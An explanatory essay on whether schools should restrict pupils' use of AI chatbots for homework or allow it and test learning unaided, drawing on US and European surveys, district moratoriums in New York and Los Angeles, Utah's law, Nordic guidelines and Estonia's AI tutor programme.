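# Should schools restrict pupils' use of AI chatbots, or allow it and check the homework?

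## What chatbots do with homework, and what schools have to decide

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a conversational AI system that answers almost any request and was not built for a particular course or age group. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, pupils have been able to use chatbots to do most written homework in seconds, and schools have had to choose a response. They can restrict chatbots, allow them and check what pupils have learned, or provide a supervised tutoring tool instead. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from the United States, where local school districts set many of the rules.

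### One problem, three requests

In a standard algebra exercise, a school sells 120 tickets for a play, at $6 for adults and $4 for children, and takes $580. To find how many adults came, the pupil has to see that the story contains two facts about two unknown numbers, write them as equations (a + c = 120 and 6a + 4c = 580) and solve them. The answer is 50 adults and 70 children.

A pupil who types in the problem and asks for the answer gets the equations, the working, the result, and a check that the ticket sales add up to the takings. She can copy it all onto the sheet. If the homework is a short essay on whether Macbeth causes his own downfall, the chatbot writes the essay, and will redo it in the style of a fourteen-year-old if she asks. Chatbots can easily do ordinary school assignments. *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), a report from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that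 studies children and technology, says that in one test Google's AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, completed every homework assignment that the testers gave it.

If the pupil asks for an explanation instead, the chatbot sets out why two unknowns need two equations, which sentence of the problem gives which equation, and how to substitute one into the other. The pupil can ask for simpler words, or for a fresh problem of the same kind. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, says in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that he has chatbots write sample test questions, which he then answers himself. But an explanation of the ticket problem will normally include the two equations, and writing them was the hard part. Unless the pupil goes on to solve another problem alone, she does only the arithmetic herself.

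Comments on a draft come after the pupil's own attempt. Suppose she swapped the totals and wrote 6a + 4c = 120. The chatbot can point to that line and ask her what the 120 stands for, or it can correct the line for her, depending largely on how she asks. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, told NPR that she runs finished essays through ChatGPT or the writing assistant Grammarly to have them "graded, so to speak", and then edits them herself.

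### What homework is for

Teachers set homework mainly to give pupils practice, find out what the class has understood, and produce a mark. Chatbot use undermines some of these purposes more than others.

Pupils learn from practice by doing the work themselves. A pupil learns to turn a word problem into equations by doing it several times on slightly different problems, and she gets none of that practice if she copies a chatbot's answer. An explanation from the chatbot takes away some of the practice, but it may add to it if she was stuck and would otherwise have given up, which is the case defenders of chatbots usually have in mind. If the chatbot only comments on her draft, she still makes the first attempt herself and misses only the work of finding her own mistakes, though that is also a skill.

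A teacher who finds 120 where 580 belongs on eleven sheets out of thirty knows what to reteach the next day. If those eleven pupils had asked a chatbot for comments the night before and corrected their work, she would have seen thirty correct sheets. Asking for comments reduces pupils' practice less than other uses of a chatbot do, but it can mislead the teacher as much as copying does unless pupils also hand in their uncorrected attempts.

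A copied answer makes a homework mark worthless as a measure of the pupil. Comments and explanations from a chatbot make the mark less accurate, but so did help from parents, siblings and paid tutors long before chatbots existed. Marks also give pupils a reason to copy, and some teachers have responded by changing what they mark. College Board's *High School Student Use of AI Is Surging* quotes an Ohio high school teacher who now grades process, reflection and growth more than the finished product.

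### Measuring what a pupil has learned

Suppose a pupil copies a chatbot's answer, hands in a perfect sheet, and a week later meets a similar problem in class with no device. Her homework score measures assisted performance, meaning how well a pupil does while the AI is available. Her class score comes from an unaided test, which pupils take without AI and researchers use to measure learning. The two scores can move in opposite directions. A study that finds better essays or more complete problem sets among pupils using a chatbot has measured only assisted performance, so it does not show whether they learned more.

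One risk of using chatbots for homework is usually called cognitive offloading, which means handing to a tool the thinking that the teacher meant the task to make the pupil do. Using a calculator does no harm in a physics lesson, where arithmetic is not the point, but in a times-table drill it is offloading. Common Sense Media takes a strict view of chatbots, saying that even a pupil who improves an AI answer has handed over the work of arriving at an answer before engaging with the problem.

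Pupils who use chatbots differ to begin with from pupils who do not, so comparing the two groups cannot establish whether chatbots cause pupils to learn less. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, found that 56% of children who struggle to stay focused on school assignments use AI for schoolwork at least weekly, against 45% of the others. Lower marks among heavy users might therefore reflect trouble with focus rather than the chatbot. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning pupils or whole classes by chance to use a chatbot or to study as usual. The groups then start out alike on average, so a difference in later scores that is too large for luck comes from the way they were assigned to study.

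Trials use different tests, so researchers usually report the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. If a class averages 60 on a test with an SD of 10, and the scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils score between 50 and 70. An effect of 0.2 SD is then two marks, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 58% of classmates. It is easier to raise scores on a short quiz about last week's topic than on a broad end-of-year exam, so a gain of 0.2 SD on the quiz is a smaller achievement than the same gain on the exam.

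### How many pupils use chatbots, and for what

In recent US surveys, the share of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork ranges from 54% to 84%. The lowest figure is from the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which asked specifically about chatbots. The highest is from *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Adair, Howell and colleagues, 2025), published by the College Board, which runs the SAT. That survey asked how often students used generative AI tools for schoolwork and counted even those who did so "rarely". Growth in use cannot explain the gap, because Pew ran its survey some months after the College Board. Age explains part of it, since Pew included younger teenagers who were not yet in high school, and the wording of the questions probably explains much of the rest. Adair and colleagues warn that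 wording, sampling and timing may all affect results on a technology this new.

The clearest evidence of growth in pupils' use of AI comes from RAND, a research institute that surveys its American Youth Panel repeatedly. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) compares May with December 2025. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, use rose over that period from 30% to 46% in middle school (roughly ages 11 to 14) and from 49% to 63% in high school. The College Board's rise from 79% to 84% over five months is weaker evidence. With about 600 students in each round, each figure has a margin of error of roughly three points either way, so a five-point rise is only just more than chance would produce.

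| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | Share using AI for schoolwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| College Board: Adair and colleagues | January to May 2025 | About 600 US high school students per round, unweighted | 79%, rising to 84% |
| Pew: McClain and colleagues | September to October 2025 | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17 | 54% |
| RAND: Schwartz and Diliberti | December 2025 | More than 1,000 students aged 12–29 | 46% in middle school, 63% in high school |
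| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 1,204 children aged 9–17 | About 73% (85% of the 86% who use any AI) |
| Common Sense Media | April to May 2026 | 1,017 teenagers aged 13–17 | 70% |

The March 2026 figure covers younger children, and a broad definition of AI raises it. Common Sense Media counted the AI summaries that appear above search results, which a child may read without having asked for them. Among 9- to 12-year-olds who use any AI, 74% had ever used it for schoolwork, but only 12% did so daily, compared with 30% of 16- and 17-year-olds. In a survey that NPR covered in October 2026, a higher share, 90% of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17, had used a chatbot for some purpose. The pupils came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with The Jed Foundation, the mental health charity that ran the survey, so they are not a nationally representative sample.

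Pupils make all three of the requests in the ticket example. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) reports a survey of 3,000 teenagers by Britebound, a careers nonprofit, from October and November 2025. It found that 61% used AI to find answers to homework problems, 51% to explain difficult concepts and 46% to edit their writing. Only 24% used it to draft papers. The Common Sense Media survey of spring 2026 separates the ways of taking an answer, which matters for how worried a school should be. Of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 35% get an answer and fix or improve it, 31% rewrite it to sound like themselves, and 25% use it as it stands. These groups overlap and together make up 63%. A larger share, 77%, use AI in ways that don't involve taking an answer, such as checking finished work (43%) or getting feedback on something they wrote first (40%). Counting teenagers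 who don't use AI for schoolwork, about one American teenager in six admits to copying an answer unchanged.

Most teenagers who use chatbots for schoolwork do not rely on them heavily. In Pew's sample, 10% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some of it that way, and 23% did a little. Common Sense Media found that 68% of those who use AI for schoolwork use multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 14% use a tutor such as Khanmigo.

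All of these numbers come from pupils' own reports. A pupil at a school that bans chatbots has a reason to underreport using them, and one who thinks everybody uses them may exaggerate. Small changes in a question can also produce very different answers. Prothero (2026), in *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help*, reports that nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds would turn to a chatbot for help with schoolwork before a trusted adult. In its next survey, Common Sense Media asked teenagers what they usually do first when stuck. The choices included working it out alone, asking a friend and searching the web, and 10% picked an AI tool. Pupils also can't report reliably on whether chatbots help them learn. Two-thirds of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork told Common Sense Media that it helps them understand the work, while 39% felt they were missing out on learning. In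 RAND's survey, most students thought that AI use harms critical thinking, but Heather Schwartz, who co-directs the panel, told Education Week (2026) that believing this "isn't proof" that it does.

### What districts have tried, and what a rule can act on

The Los Angeles school district banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City blocked it on district devices and networks in January 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same. But by May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" the technology, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said his district was looking into a more permissive policy. In September 2026 both districts returned to restriction. New York barred pupils up to eighth grade (about age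 14) from using AI in class, and Los Angeles imposed a one-year moratorium, a temporary restriction while officials write a lasting policy.

Between those dates, most schools chose a middle course or had no clear policy. In December 2024, 55% of the roughly 100 high school principals in the College Board's sample said their networks blocked no AI tools, and 8% said their networks blocked all of them. In June 2025, 39% of administrators said their school or district did not allow students to use generative AI, 19% said it allowed use with no policy, and 28% said it left the rules to individual teachers, departments or grade levels. In spring 2026, 35% of teenagers told Common Sense Media that they did not know or did not understand their school's rules on AI, while 23% said their school banned it and 33% said they could use it and understood the rules.

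"Ban" and "allow" are crude words for what these schools are doing, since a restriction can work on any of several things, alone or together:

- The pupil's age or grade. New York drew its line at the end of eighth grade. The companies have age limits too, and NPR notes that the minimum on most popular chatbots is 13.
- The task. A teacher can permit a chatbot for brainstorming or for checking answers and forbid it for a first draft. Rules of this kind follow the purposes of homework most closely, but they depend on knowing what the pupil did.
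- The place. A school can keep chatbots out of lessons and exams and leave the kitchen table to parents.
- The device or account. Los Angeles's moratorium covers district devices. A school can filter its own laptops, network and logins, but not a pupil's phone or personal account.
- The product. A district can approve some tools and block the rest. In the College Board's sample, 14% of principals said that their network allowed only tools that the school or district sponsored.

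Parents, teachers and officials argue for three main positions. Supporters of restriction want schools to keep chatbots away from some or all pupils, at least until there is good evidence that children can use them without coming to harm or losing the practice that schoolwork provides. Supporters of open use with checks would let pupils use any chatbot for homework and have the school test what they can do without it. Supporters of a supervised tutor want schools to replace the open chatbot with one configured for teaching, which gives hints, follows the teacher's material and holds back answers. A district can combine these approaches, as New York has done in part by allowing its high schools to use a limited set of approved tools.

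Schools that allow open use of chatbots still have some checks on learning. Even a school with no AI rule gives classroom tests, and its pupils sit state exams without a chatbot. Schools differ in how often they check, how soon after the homework they do so, and whether the pupil's grade depends on the result. A school that lifts its restrictions and changes nothing else may not find out until June that a pupil stopped practising in October.

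## The case for restricting chatbots

Supporters of restriction argue that schoolwork is practice, so most of its value lies in the effort, and that young children cannot yet judge when a tool is doing their thinking for them. They add that companies did not design general-purpose chatbots for children, and conclude that anyone who wants chatbots in class should first show that the tools help. By December 2026, Norway, Denmark, Utah and the two largest school districts in the United States had adopted rules that at least partly follow this argument.

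### The argument and its premises

New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own" when he announced the city's moratorium in September 2026. A state senator, Robert Jackson, said there was "something sacred in the struggle to understand", according to the NYC Mayor's Office in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Denmark's education minister, Magnus Heunicke, likewise said in Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026) that children should learn to read, write and do arithmetic themselves, and to solve problems without help from chatbots.

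The case for restricting chatbots rests partly on the factual claim that pupils learn by making the effort themselves. If that is true, pupils who skip the effort should do worse on unaided tests, which experiments can check. The case also rests on a value judgement about what schools should teach, which experiments can't settle. For example, a parent may want her son to be able to write an essay alone even if all his future employers give him a chatbot.

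Some effort isn't worth protecting, such as doing arithmetic by hand in a physics lesson, and New York City's school officials accept this. When they chose AI tools for a few high school classes, they looked for writing and maths tools "where the student does their own thinking", according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

Young children often lack the knowledge, critical thinking and self-regulation to use a chatbot responsibly, Norway's education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, said in Universal-Sci's *Norway to restrict primary school pupils use of AI*. To use one well for homework, a pupil has to notice that she is stuck, ask for a hint when the full answer is just as easy to get, and check whether the reply is right. A child who has not yet learned to turn a word problem into equations may not see that the chatbot has done that part for her.

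The premise that younger pupils show less restraint can be tested, but the available figures give it little support at the ages where officials have drawn the line. In a Danish ministry survey, 44% of pupils in grades 6 and 8 (roughly ages 12 to 15) used AI for schoolwork, and 23% of those users got answers from it without solving the task themselves. Common Sense Media found a similar share, 25%, of American teenage users taking answers as they stand. The two surveys asked different questions, but their figures don't suggest that the younger group shows much less restraint. Neither survey covers seven-year-olds, for whom the premise is more plausible. Norway and Denmark both draw the line at about 13, and New York at about 14. Pupils in each place move to a new stage of school at that age, so officials probably chose the exact number for convenience.

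The claim that chatbots were not designed for children is mostly true, but it is a weaker argument for restricting them than its supporters suggest. Schools use plenty of things that were not designed for children, such as spreadsheets and newspapers. The design matters if it makes a chatbot worse for a learner, for example because adults at work usually want the answer, while a pupil usually needs to find it. The claim also cannot justify removing products that companies built for classrooms, as New York has also done. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, counts more than 38 classroom programs that the city has dropped or stripped of their AI features, including Amira, a reading program.

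Supporters of restriction need to argue that a school without good evidence either way should say no to chatbots. Andrew Gounardes, a New York state senator, complained of "big promises of benefits but little evidence to back them up". Robert Carroll, a member of the state assembly, objected to "experimenting on children with rapidly evolving technology".

Where to put the burden of proof is a value judgement, but putting it on those who want to allow chatbots relies on the factual assumption that waiting does little harm. Suppose a school thinks chatbots are as likely to speed up a ten-year-old's progress as to slow it down, and by the same amount. If she can make up a missed gain later but would struggle to repair a loss, the school should wait, even though the average effect is zero. The assumption is reasonable for most children, since a thirteen-year-old can learn to use a chatbot faster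 than she can make up for never having understood fractions. It is weaker for a child who is already behind and has nobody at home to help her, because if an AI tutor would help her, a year's delay does her some harm.

Opponents of restrictions can also point out that schools routinely adopt worksheets and textbooks without a randomised trial. Supporters usually reply that a worksheet can't do the exercise for the pupil. That seems to me a good reason to ask for more evidence about chatbots that hand over answers, but a weaker one for a program that only listens to a child read aloud.

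### The rules as of December 2026

| Place | Pupils who should not use generative AI | Pupils who may | Form and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Grades 1–7 (about ages 6–13), as a general rule | Grades 8–10, gradually; upper secondary, to prepare for study and work | National recommendations from autumn 2026, open to revision |
| Denmark | Grades below 7 | Grades 7–9, where it helps learning in the subject | National guidelines, November 2026 |
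| New York City | Age 2 through eighth grade | Some high school classes, with approved tools | One-year moratorium, 2026–27 |
| Los Angeles | All, on district devices | None | Restriction for 2026–27, under review |
| Utah | All, unless a teacher authorises a specific use | Those with a teacher's authorisation | State law; districts must adopt a policy before July 2027 |

Norway's rules are less strict than headlines suggested. Reuters ran the headline *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026), but Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* shows that the government had asked its education directorate for national recommendations. In grades 8 to 10, teachers must learn to use AI before they introduce it to pupils. Pupils who need AI tools for adapted education keep them, and Nordtun said that good AI, used well, can help in language teaching.

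Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, justified the rules partly by the country's falling results in PISA and PIRLS, two international tests of pupils' skills. Chatbots did not cause that fall. The latest results available when he spoke, in June 2026, came from tests taken in 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His argument is stronger as one about risk, because skipping steps in learning does more harm to pupils whose reading is already getting worse.

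The parliamentary proposal behind the Norwegian rules, in Stortinget's *Innst. 268 S*, aimed to prevent cheating. Three members of parliament wanted age-adapted guidelines, a secure browser in every school for written assessments, and changes to the form of exams. They saw no conflict between keeping chatbots away from young pupils and testing pupils without them.

Denmark followed on 25 November 2026 with guidelines similar to Norway's. Under them, schools should teach pupils in grades 4 to 6 about AI, but pupils should not use it for schoolwork before grade 7.

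New York City's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the system, and bars any software that lets them use generative AI. Hidalgo notes that the city also blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services in every grade, including high school, along with companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. High schools can apply to join one of five pilots. The city caps these at 50,000 pupils and five classes per school, and a trained teacher must supervise all use. Pupils use Quill, a reading and writing tool, for 15 minutes a week, and Edia, a maths coach, for 20. The district's instruction for Edia is "In-class practice only, never homework".

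The city exempts career courses that require AI, tools that English learners need, and assistive technology for pupils with disabilities. Every high school pupil must complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and how to use it. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons and handle routine tasks, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour, or decide who moves up or graduates.

Los Angeles extended its restriction to older pupils but put far less in writing. Board members were surprised to learn of the moratorium at the first meeting of their own AI committee, according to the Los Angeles Times report reproduced in Syracuse University's *Jing Lei Discusses AI Ban with Los Angeles Times* (2026). One of them, Nick Melvoin, told staff at the meeting that he did not think it was "well-publicized", The LA Local reported. The restriction applies to an estimated 378,000 pupils. Before the moratorium,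 pupils aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools after taking a course in digital citizenship and reading the district's policy, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive. The committee will recommend rules for later years, according to News From The States.

Utah's legislature told the state school board to post a model AI policy before 1 December 2026. Districts must adopt it or their own version, and the model applies to any district that does neither. Under the model policy, set out in the Utah Code's *Model artificial intelligence use policy* (2026), pupils may not use generative AI to complete academic work unless a teacher authorises it for a specific instructional purpose. The rule applies to the work itself, so unlike the New York and Los Angeles rules, it covers homework done on a pupil's own phone. The law, Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026), also requires the board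 to bar homework that needs the internet or school technology up to grade 6. But the model policy must also encourage "a reduction in student and educator workload" through AI, which is an odd aim for pupils if the effort is what teaches them.

### How far the rules apply their own standard of proof

Utah law requires school districts to ensure that a piece of technology is "demonstrated to have significant educational value" and effective in supporting learning before they let a school use it in class. But each district makes that judgement itself, and the legislature left the state board to work out how to measure whether these requirements are effective.

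New York announced in September that it would apply a similar test, reviewing every classroom tool for evidence of instructional impact, among other things. But the district's policy page describes a narrower review process, which currently covers data privacy and security. Officials say they are committed to building the capacity to judge instructional effectiveness. They chose the five pilot tools on privacy, teaching approach and similar criteria, and are still developing what they call a "limited evaluation plan".

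The moratorium will also produce little evidence about the pupils it covers. The city stopped AI use in all its lower grades at once, so it cannot compare eighth-graders who use a supervised tool with eighth-graders who do not. The pilots involve older pupils, in schools that applied to take part, for a few minutes a week. A new advisory group, the Technology in Schools Coalition, must recommend a lasting policy in April 2027, before the school year is over, but in late November the district was still telling families that it was forming the group. To learn about younger children, the city could choose some middle schools by lottery for a supervised trial and keep the others under the moratorium.

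Without something like that, the burden of proof keeps the restriction in place indefinitely. That should concern supporters who described the pause as a way to gather evidence, though it won't bother those who believe on principle that young children should do without chatbots.

### Who pressed for the rules, and where they disagree

Much of the pressure for restrictions in both cities came from parents. In March 2026 New York's school officials proposed a traffic-light system that put almost all pupil use in the yellow category and left decisions to individual teachers. Mills Rodrigo recounts that after an outcry the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". Kelly Clancy, founder of Parents for A.I. Caution, credits the September policy to parents who spoke out. A majority of the City Council had also endorsed a pause. Teachers took part through the AI Moratorium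 Coalition, which includes members of a rank-and-file caucus in the city's teachers' union.

In Los Angeles the campaign came from Schools Beyond Screens, a parents' group that objects to more than chatbots. One parent, Sandra Martinez Roe, wants the district to spend its money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants instead. She told Education Week, "We need humans. We don't need computers. We don't need AI." To answer her, supporters of chatbots would have to show that an AI tool does more for pupils than a teaching assistant at the same cost, not only that it is harmless.

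Supporters of Utah's bill used milder language. The state's parent-teacher association backed it but insisted it was "not a safety law or a ban" (Utah PTA, *Classroom Technology Amendments*, 2026). KSL's *Utah's 'tip of the spear' strategy* reports that state leaders speak of a "middle path".

Campaigners disagree with officials, and sometimes with each other, about how far restrictions should go. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the New York coalition, wants more restrictions in high schools because she thinks teenagers are "extremely vulnerable" to leaning on chatbots for emotional support. Her safety argument would apply even to a seventeen-year-old who never used a chatbot for homework. The argument that pupils need to practise skills themselves gives less support for a strict rule at that age, since older pupils have had more time to build those skills.

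The coalition also objects to the pilots, the lack of measures for judging tools, and the light limits on staff. Opponents of restrictions have complained about staff use too, as the title of Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* suggests. If the reason for restricting pupils is that they need practice, the difference in treatment makes sense, because a teacher who drafts a quiz with AI is not trying to learn how to write quizzes. Restricting teachers needs a separate reason, such as errors in the material or the privacy of pupils' work.

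Some campaigners want restrictions to last more than one school year. In September 2026, Chicago school board candidates were signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). New York's coalition wants a complete moratorium on classroom AI.

### The Brookings argument for slowing down

The most developed defence of the new rules is *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It distinguishes between narrow and wide AI. Narrow applications use vetted content within good teaching, and Brookings thinks they can bring real benefits. It sees larger risks in wide use, where young people spend a lot of time with general-purpose chatbots. Its main concern is that pupils will bypass effortful thinking. A district can therefore pause pupils' use of chatbots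 and keep the applications that help. Brookings gives the examples of translation for pupils who are learning the language, and Dutch projects in which teachers name a classroom problem and researchers help them build a tool for it. Many of its best examples involve adults using AI to support pupils.

The main new evidence for restricting chatbots comes from Estonia, which gave pupils in grades 11 and 12 an education version of ChatGPT, called ITI, designed to support reasoning rather than simply give answers. Teachers also received training. After a year, 73.4% of teachers agreed that pupils could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it. Many pupils said they now asked AI before asking their teachers.

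These are survey answers, with no comparison group and no test scores. Teachers may also have been describing work students did with ordinary chatbots on their own phones. Students' lukewarm ratings of ITI are weak evidence, since a tool that makes people work may well be less popular than one that doesn't. If the teachers were right about ITI, the finding is a problem for Brookings, because ITI had the teacher training and purpose-built design that are supposed to make narrow AI safe. But ITI was also a version of ChatGPT, so it falls somewhere between the two categories, as will many of the products a district considers.

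Brookings' remaining reason is that parents have lost trust in technology companies. It cites roughly 6,500 public comments in New York, and an AI assistant that Los Angeles abandoned after the supplier went bankrupt and a whistleblower raised concerns about pupils' data. It also reports that 83% of parents believe children need to learn to think critically without relying on AI, though a parent could agree with that and still want a chatbot to comment on her daughter's draft. Parents' distrust is a sound reason for an elected school board to move slowly, because a policy that parents oppose is unlikely to last, but distrust does not show that chatbots harm learning.

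### Will restricted pupils be unprepared for work?

Critics of restrictions say that pupils kept away from AI will be unprepared for workplaces that rely on it. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC and sits on New York City's advisory group, welcomed much of the city's policy but recommended giving high school pupils more than an hour a week with career-related AI tools. Brookings replies that pupils must learn to think before learning to use tools that "think for or with them".

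The argument for restricting chatbots is convincing for young children. A pupil who is ten in 2026 will finish high school in about 2034, and much of what she could learn now about phrasing requests to a chatbot will be out of date by then. Her knowledge of the subject will stay useful for longer. If a chatbot answers that a school sold 70 adult tickets and 50 children's tickets, she can multiply by the ticket prices and find that the total is $620, not the $580 given in the problem, but only if she understands the problem well enough to think of checking. An essay on Macbeth can't be checked so quickly, and judging one takes even more knowledge.

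Schools can also teach pupils about AI without letting it do their work. Denmark plans this for grades 4 to 6, and Utah is adding AI to its computer science standards. Judging by the Danish figures, children in these places already have plenty of contact with chatbots, but they may have no one to show them how to use one well. A moratorium doesn't change that unless the school teaches it separately. New York's AI lessons are for high schools only.

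The reply is much weaker for a seventeen-year-old who will start work or college within a year. Norway's plan allows for this by having upper secondary pupils learn to use AI for further study and jobs. New York offers its older pupils 90 minutes of lessons a year, plus career courses and a pilot for some. In Los Angeles, a pupil who had earned access to approved tools lost it for her final year of school.

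Neither side has long-term evidence, because ChatGPT is too new for anyone to have followed children who went without it at ten into their first jobs. For now, the best evidence on whether pupils need to develop thinking skills before using chatbots comes from shorter studies of what they can do unaided after using one.

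## The case for open use with checked homework

Supporters of open use with checks mostly agree with New York's officials that pupils should be able to think without a chatbot, but they disagree about what schools should control to achieve this. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, posted advice he had given to a school board, which Profiel Actueel's *Former OpenAI researcher* (2025) reproduces in full. He told the board to assume that pupils had used AI for any work done outside the classroom, so teachers should do most of their grading in class, where they can watch pupils work. Pupils would still have a reason to learn at home, because they would know they were going to be tested without AI.

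Karpathy has a stake in the matter, since he founded Eureka Labs, a start-up that plans a school in which AI assistants guide students (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy declares the war on AI homework lost*). But teachers without such a stake have reached similar views. Lisa Apau, a high school science teacher in Massachusetts, says of pupils' AI use, "I'm not going to fight that battle" (Igbonoba, 2025, *‘We Need to Reimagine What We Can Do’*). She encourages pupils to use AI when they don't understand the material, and has her anatomy classes draw parts of the body, which is harder to fake. Al Rabanera, a maths teacher in California, tells every new class that he knows they use AI (Toppo, 2026, *The End of Homework*). He no longer sends home problems that pupils can paste into a chatbot, and often has them write their own word problems.

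Supporters of open use generally argue that pupils will use chatbots at home whatever the school says. They also argue that some of this use helps pupils, especially those with nobody else to ask, and that as adults they will need to judge what an AI produces. They conclude that schools should test what pupils can do alone, stop policing how they practised, and drop rules that only honest pupils obey.

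### Pupils will use chatbots at home anyway

Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, is the most prominent politician to argue this way. "If you regulate AI out of school, you're risking significant cognitive decline", she says in Politico's *Kristina Kallas* (2026), because pupils will use it regardless. She grew up under Soviet rule and recalls people spending most of their days working out how to get round the bans. Linnar Viik, who co-founded Estonia's national programme, says in the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* that education "cannot ignore or ban new technologies". An opinion piece in Euronews (2026) praises the Estonians for giving up on the "impossible" task of shielding the young from AI.

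Estonia provides a supervised AI tutor at school, ITI (the education version of ChatGPT), and doesn't try to control which AI tools pupils use at home. One of the organisers told Eesti Elu that competing with the tools pupils already use at home would be "a pointless effort".

The premise is well supported for teenagers. USC's *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway* found as much AI use in American schools with bans as in those without. The premise is weaker for younger children, since few use AI for schoolwork every day and parents have more say over a nine-year-old's phone than a sixteen-year-old's.

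Even where the premise is true, it shows only that a school can't rely on a ban, not that it should lift one. New York and Los Angeles already leave home use to parents, so the premise counts mainly against rules like Utah's, which cover homework even on a pupil's own phone. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, concludes that because schools control AI only on campus, they must teach pupils when to use it and when not to. Ross advises schools on AI for a living, but the point is fair.

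A teacher can also accept that pupils use AI at home and move the work into the classroom. Chanea Bond, an English teacher in Fort Worth, Texas, has her pupils write nearly everything by hand, according to Michigan Public's *To keep AI out of her classroom, this high school English teacher* (2026). Her classroom resembles the one Karpathy recommends, except that she also wants pupils to practise without AI. To refute her, supporters of open use need to show that chatbots help pupils at home.

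### Help for pupils who have nobody to ask

Suppose a pupil gets stuck on the ticket problem at nine in the evening, and her parents are at work or never learned algebra. Instead of leaving it blank or copying from a friend, she can keep asking a chatbot for explanations until the problem makes sense.

Some pupils use chatbots in this way. Jolie Lahey, a California 11th-grader quoted in Fortune (2025), says her English teacher showed her class how to upload study guides to ChatGPT and have it quiz them, then explain what they got wrong. Ashley Kannan, an Illinois history teacher, told Toppo about a pupil whose English teacher had assigned an essay on the American dream without explaining the term. The pupil talked it over with Gemini until she understood the idea better.

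The International Baccalaureate, which runs school courses and exams in many countries, argues in *Artificial intelligence (AI) tools* (2023) that because a pupil can learn from work that a teacher helped with, she can also learn from work that an AI helped with.

The same product can also do pupils' work for them. Justin Reich, who directs MIT's Teaching Systems Lab, told Toppo that developers of AI tutors are putting a "Carefully teach me this stuff" button next to a "Do everything for me" button. Pupils with nobody to ask for help may have the strongest reasons to press the second one. In *These teachers fight AI cheating with classes that force students to show* (Tiku, 2026), Hannah Scharlin-Pettee, who teaches 10th-graders in Oakland, says that pupils who work at night to support their families have more incentive to use AI. She adds that many pupils who were already apathetic about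 school have also taken to chatbots. Opponents of open use are therefore often most worried about the same pupils its supporters most want to help.

Supporters reply that a school's restriction does little for this pupil, since she still has her phone, and that the school can help her in person. Denise Pope, who studies cheating at Stanford, advises teachers to start homework in class, where they can look around the room for ten minutes and see who has finished and who is stuck. That is good advice, but a school with a ban could follow it too. Open use has the advantage only if struggling pupils mostly ask chatbots for explanations, and a few good examples aren't enough evidence that they do.

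Tom Loveless, a longtime education researcher, told Toppo that teachers may also set more homework if they believe that pupils are now "semi-tutored". More homework would suit pupils like Lahey but make copying more tempting for those who work at night.

### Learning to judge what a chatbot writes

Many supporters of open use think schools should teach pupils to judge AI output, just as they teach them to judge a newspaper or a website. The IB wants pupils to look for bias, oversimplification and one-sided arguments, and to try other prompts to see whether the answer changes.

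A science teacher described such a lesson in Education Week in 2023. The teacher gave pupils ChatGPT's answers to questions from their coming test on force and motion, and asked them to improve the answers. The pupils were indignant that a robot might be smarter than they were. One replaced words that she thought would confuse people. Another noticed that the chatbot had written about force without saying which kind, which she could spot only because she knew there were several kinds.

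In The Independent's *Should schools teach your kid how to use AI?* (2026), Shelby Reynolds, who works on instructional technology for a Washington state school district, says that schools have a duty to teach pupils to use AI before they "walk out into the world". Jared Greene compares learning to use AI to learning to type, though his company, Inspirit AI, sells courses in it. Kelly Clancy, of Parents for A.I. Caution, replies that "using AI is the easiest thing in the world to do", and that pupils need to learn the hard things first.

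Kallas partly agrees with Clancy. She says that pupils must first have basic knowledge, literacy and numeracy, and that they must know some facts by heart, such as the year the Second World War began. The two therefore disagree mostly about how much knowledge is enough, and at what age.

The argument has also weakened as chatbots have improved. In 2023 supporters could say that chatbots made frequent mistakes and pupils had to learn to catch them. Anna Mills, a college English instructor, now tells colleagues that AI agents, which can take actions on a computer, check their own facts and probably do homework tasks better than a human. Pupils now have few plain errors to catch in ordinary homework answers, so they mostly have to judge quality, which takes more knowledge of the subject.

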